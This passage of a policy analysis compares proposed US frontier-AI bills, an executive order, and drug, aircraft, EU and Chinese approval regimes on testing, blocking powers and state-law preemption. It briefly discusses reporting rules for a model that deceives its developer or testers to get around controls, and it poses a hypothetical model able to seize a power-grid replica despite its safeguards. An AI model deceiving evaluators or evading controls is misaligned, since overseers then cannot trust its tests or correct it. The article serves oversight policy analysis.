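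Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the changes took seven weeks, closed gaps and added an emergency power. The bill puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

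One gap remained in the FRONTIER Act in July. Companies would have to report a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, but only if this happened "outside a designed evaluation", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This means companies don't have to file a report each time a red team deliberately provokes bad behaviour. But under this part of the definition, they also wouldn't have to report a model that deceived its testers during a safety test, which officials would probably want to know about before launch.

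### Bills that would let officials block a model

By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A proposal from Anthropic leaked in October. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

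Three stronger bills were on the table by 4 December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had announced the MONITOR Act the day before, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests and in what happens before a release:

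| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests or audits | Power over release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Take part in testing | Energy Department | Ban only for refusing to take part | Not mentioned |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Company, checked by licensed auditors | Court injunction for violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
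| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Keeps them |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Keeps them |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block | Keeps them |

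The MONITOR Act is the bill that most resembles drug approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though a statute could also give companies procedural rights.

They call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before the companies' own staff used them and before release. This is almost the reverse of the aircraft system, in which a manufacturer's employees act for the government. The Act would give officials closer knowledge of a model than a 30-day review does. But it would need many more skilled testers than CAISI has, and those testers would work every day beside people who might later offer them a job.

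The SAFE draft has two provisions with no equivalent in E.O. 14409. One would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The other would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban AI research that runs entirely without people.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that Beyer had criticised E.O. 14409 in June for its "absence of clear guidance on how identified threats would be addressed". His bill would address that with standards, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model. The sponsors also promised companies due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

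The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, companies would have until about September 2028 to comply. At the pace of its recent Astra releases, OpenAI could release seven more models in the meantime.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. The newest proposals are only weeks old, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

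The next Congress looks more favourable, because Democrats won both houses in November. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. In October she published six principles that she wants legislation and executive action on frontier AI to follow (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Democrats will be able to hold hearings and bring bills to a vote in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need some Republican votes.

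They would need many more to overcome a veto, which takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three new bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte, who helped write the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Trump has given little sign of wanting a binding law. Duball described the September accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still called the accord "nonbinding" on 3 December, the day Schiff announced his licensing bill. But Trump's administration has already stopped one model and limited the launch of another, so he may object less to the power to block or restrict models than to Congress writing the rules for it. He might also sign a weaker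 provision if Congress attached it to something he needed, such as a defence bill.

State AI laws are the obvious thing to bargain over, because Trump and many AI companies want Congress to override them, and an executive order cannot do that alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act proposed federal rules for frontier models in exchange for a three-year suspension of state laws on model development. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but says the override would make it do more harm than good.

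The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three functions. Representative Scott Peters still welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. By contrast, safety and consumer groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked senators in a September letter published by ARI (2026) for binding standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

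The three newest bills all follow the groups on that last point. This makes them stronger as safety laws but probably harder to pass, because they leave out the concession that Trump and the industry most wanted. A law that requires disclosure and outside audits, with a limited override of state law, seems more likely in 2027 than one that requires a licence. Another serious incident could change that quickly, as Mythos did in April.

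### One dangerous finding under six systems

Suppose testers find, ten days before a launch, that a new model can take over a replica of a power company's control system and that the model's safeguards do not stop it.

E.O. 14409 allows a company to release a new model even if it is asked to wait. If the company refuses to wait, the Commerce Department might send it an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

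For a drug, the closest equivalent is a trial volunteer's death from liver failure. If the company suspects that its drug caused this unexpected death, it has to tell the FDA within seven days. The agency can then halt the trial or, later, refuse approval. An aircraft maker that found a dangerous fault in the flight controls would have to correct it before the FAA certified the design. The 737 MAX showed that this safeguard depends on the people who know about a fault telling the officials who decide whether to certify the design.

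A company covered by the EU AI Act would have to assess and reduce the risk. It could add a filter, judge the remaining risk acceptable and launch on schedule. If the European Commission disagreed, it could demand access to the model, repeat the test and require stronger protection or a recall, but customers might already have had the model for weeks.

In China, the standard tests would probably miss the problem because they mostly concern content. If the regulator found out anyway, it could refuse the filing, and the service would stay closed to the public.

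Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company might discover this themselves, possibly before the company's staff had started using the model. The Commerce Secretary could then block the release. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the same finding would go in a report to the company, which could release the model the next day if it had cooperated with the tests.

The table below compares the six systems on the previous section's eight questions. The SAFE AI Act represents the US bills, although MONITOR would be stricter when the government does not respond, because a company could not release a model until it had approval. Some entries for SAFE are open because its sponsors are still taking comments on the draft.

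| Question | E.O. 14409 | US drugs | US aircraft | EU AI Act | China | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a secret threshold, if the company takes part | Plan to sell a new drug | New design or major change | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Public service that could influence opinion | Internal or external use of a frontier model |
| Burden of proof | None | Company shows safety and effectiveness | Company shows that it meets standards | Company assesses and reduces its own risks | Company shows that it passes content tests | Model must meet government standards |
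| Time | Up to 30 days of access | 180 days by statute; goals of 6 or 10 months | No general deadline | No waiting period | No fixed limit in the 2023 measures | Not settled |
| Silence | Company may release | No sale | No certificate | Company may release | No public launch | Company may probably release if it meets the standards |
| Power to refuse | No | Yes | Yes | No advance approval, but can restrict or recall | Yes | Yes |
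| Appeal | None in the order | Hearing, then a federal court | Federal court | EU courts | None in the 2023 measures | Sponsors promise due process |
| Publication | Test and framework unpublished | Decisions and redacted refusal letters | Standards and certificates | Rules public; full risk reports go to the AI Office | Standard and list of accepted services | Sponsors promise more transparency |
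| Funding | Existing agency budgets | Mostly company fees | Mostly public money | Public money; companies pay for their own tests | Public money; companies pay for their own assessments | Not settled |
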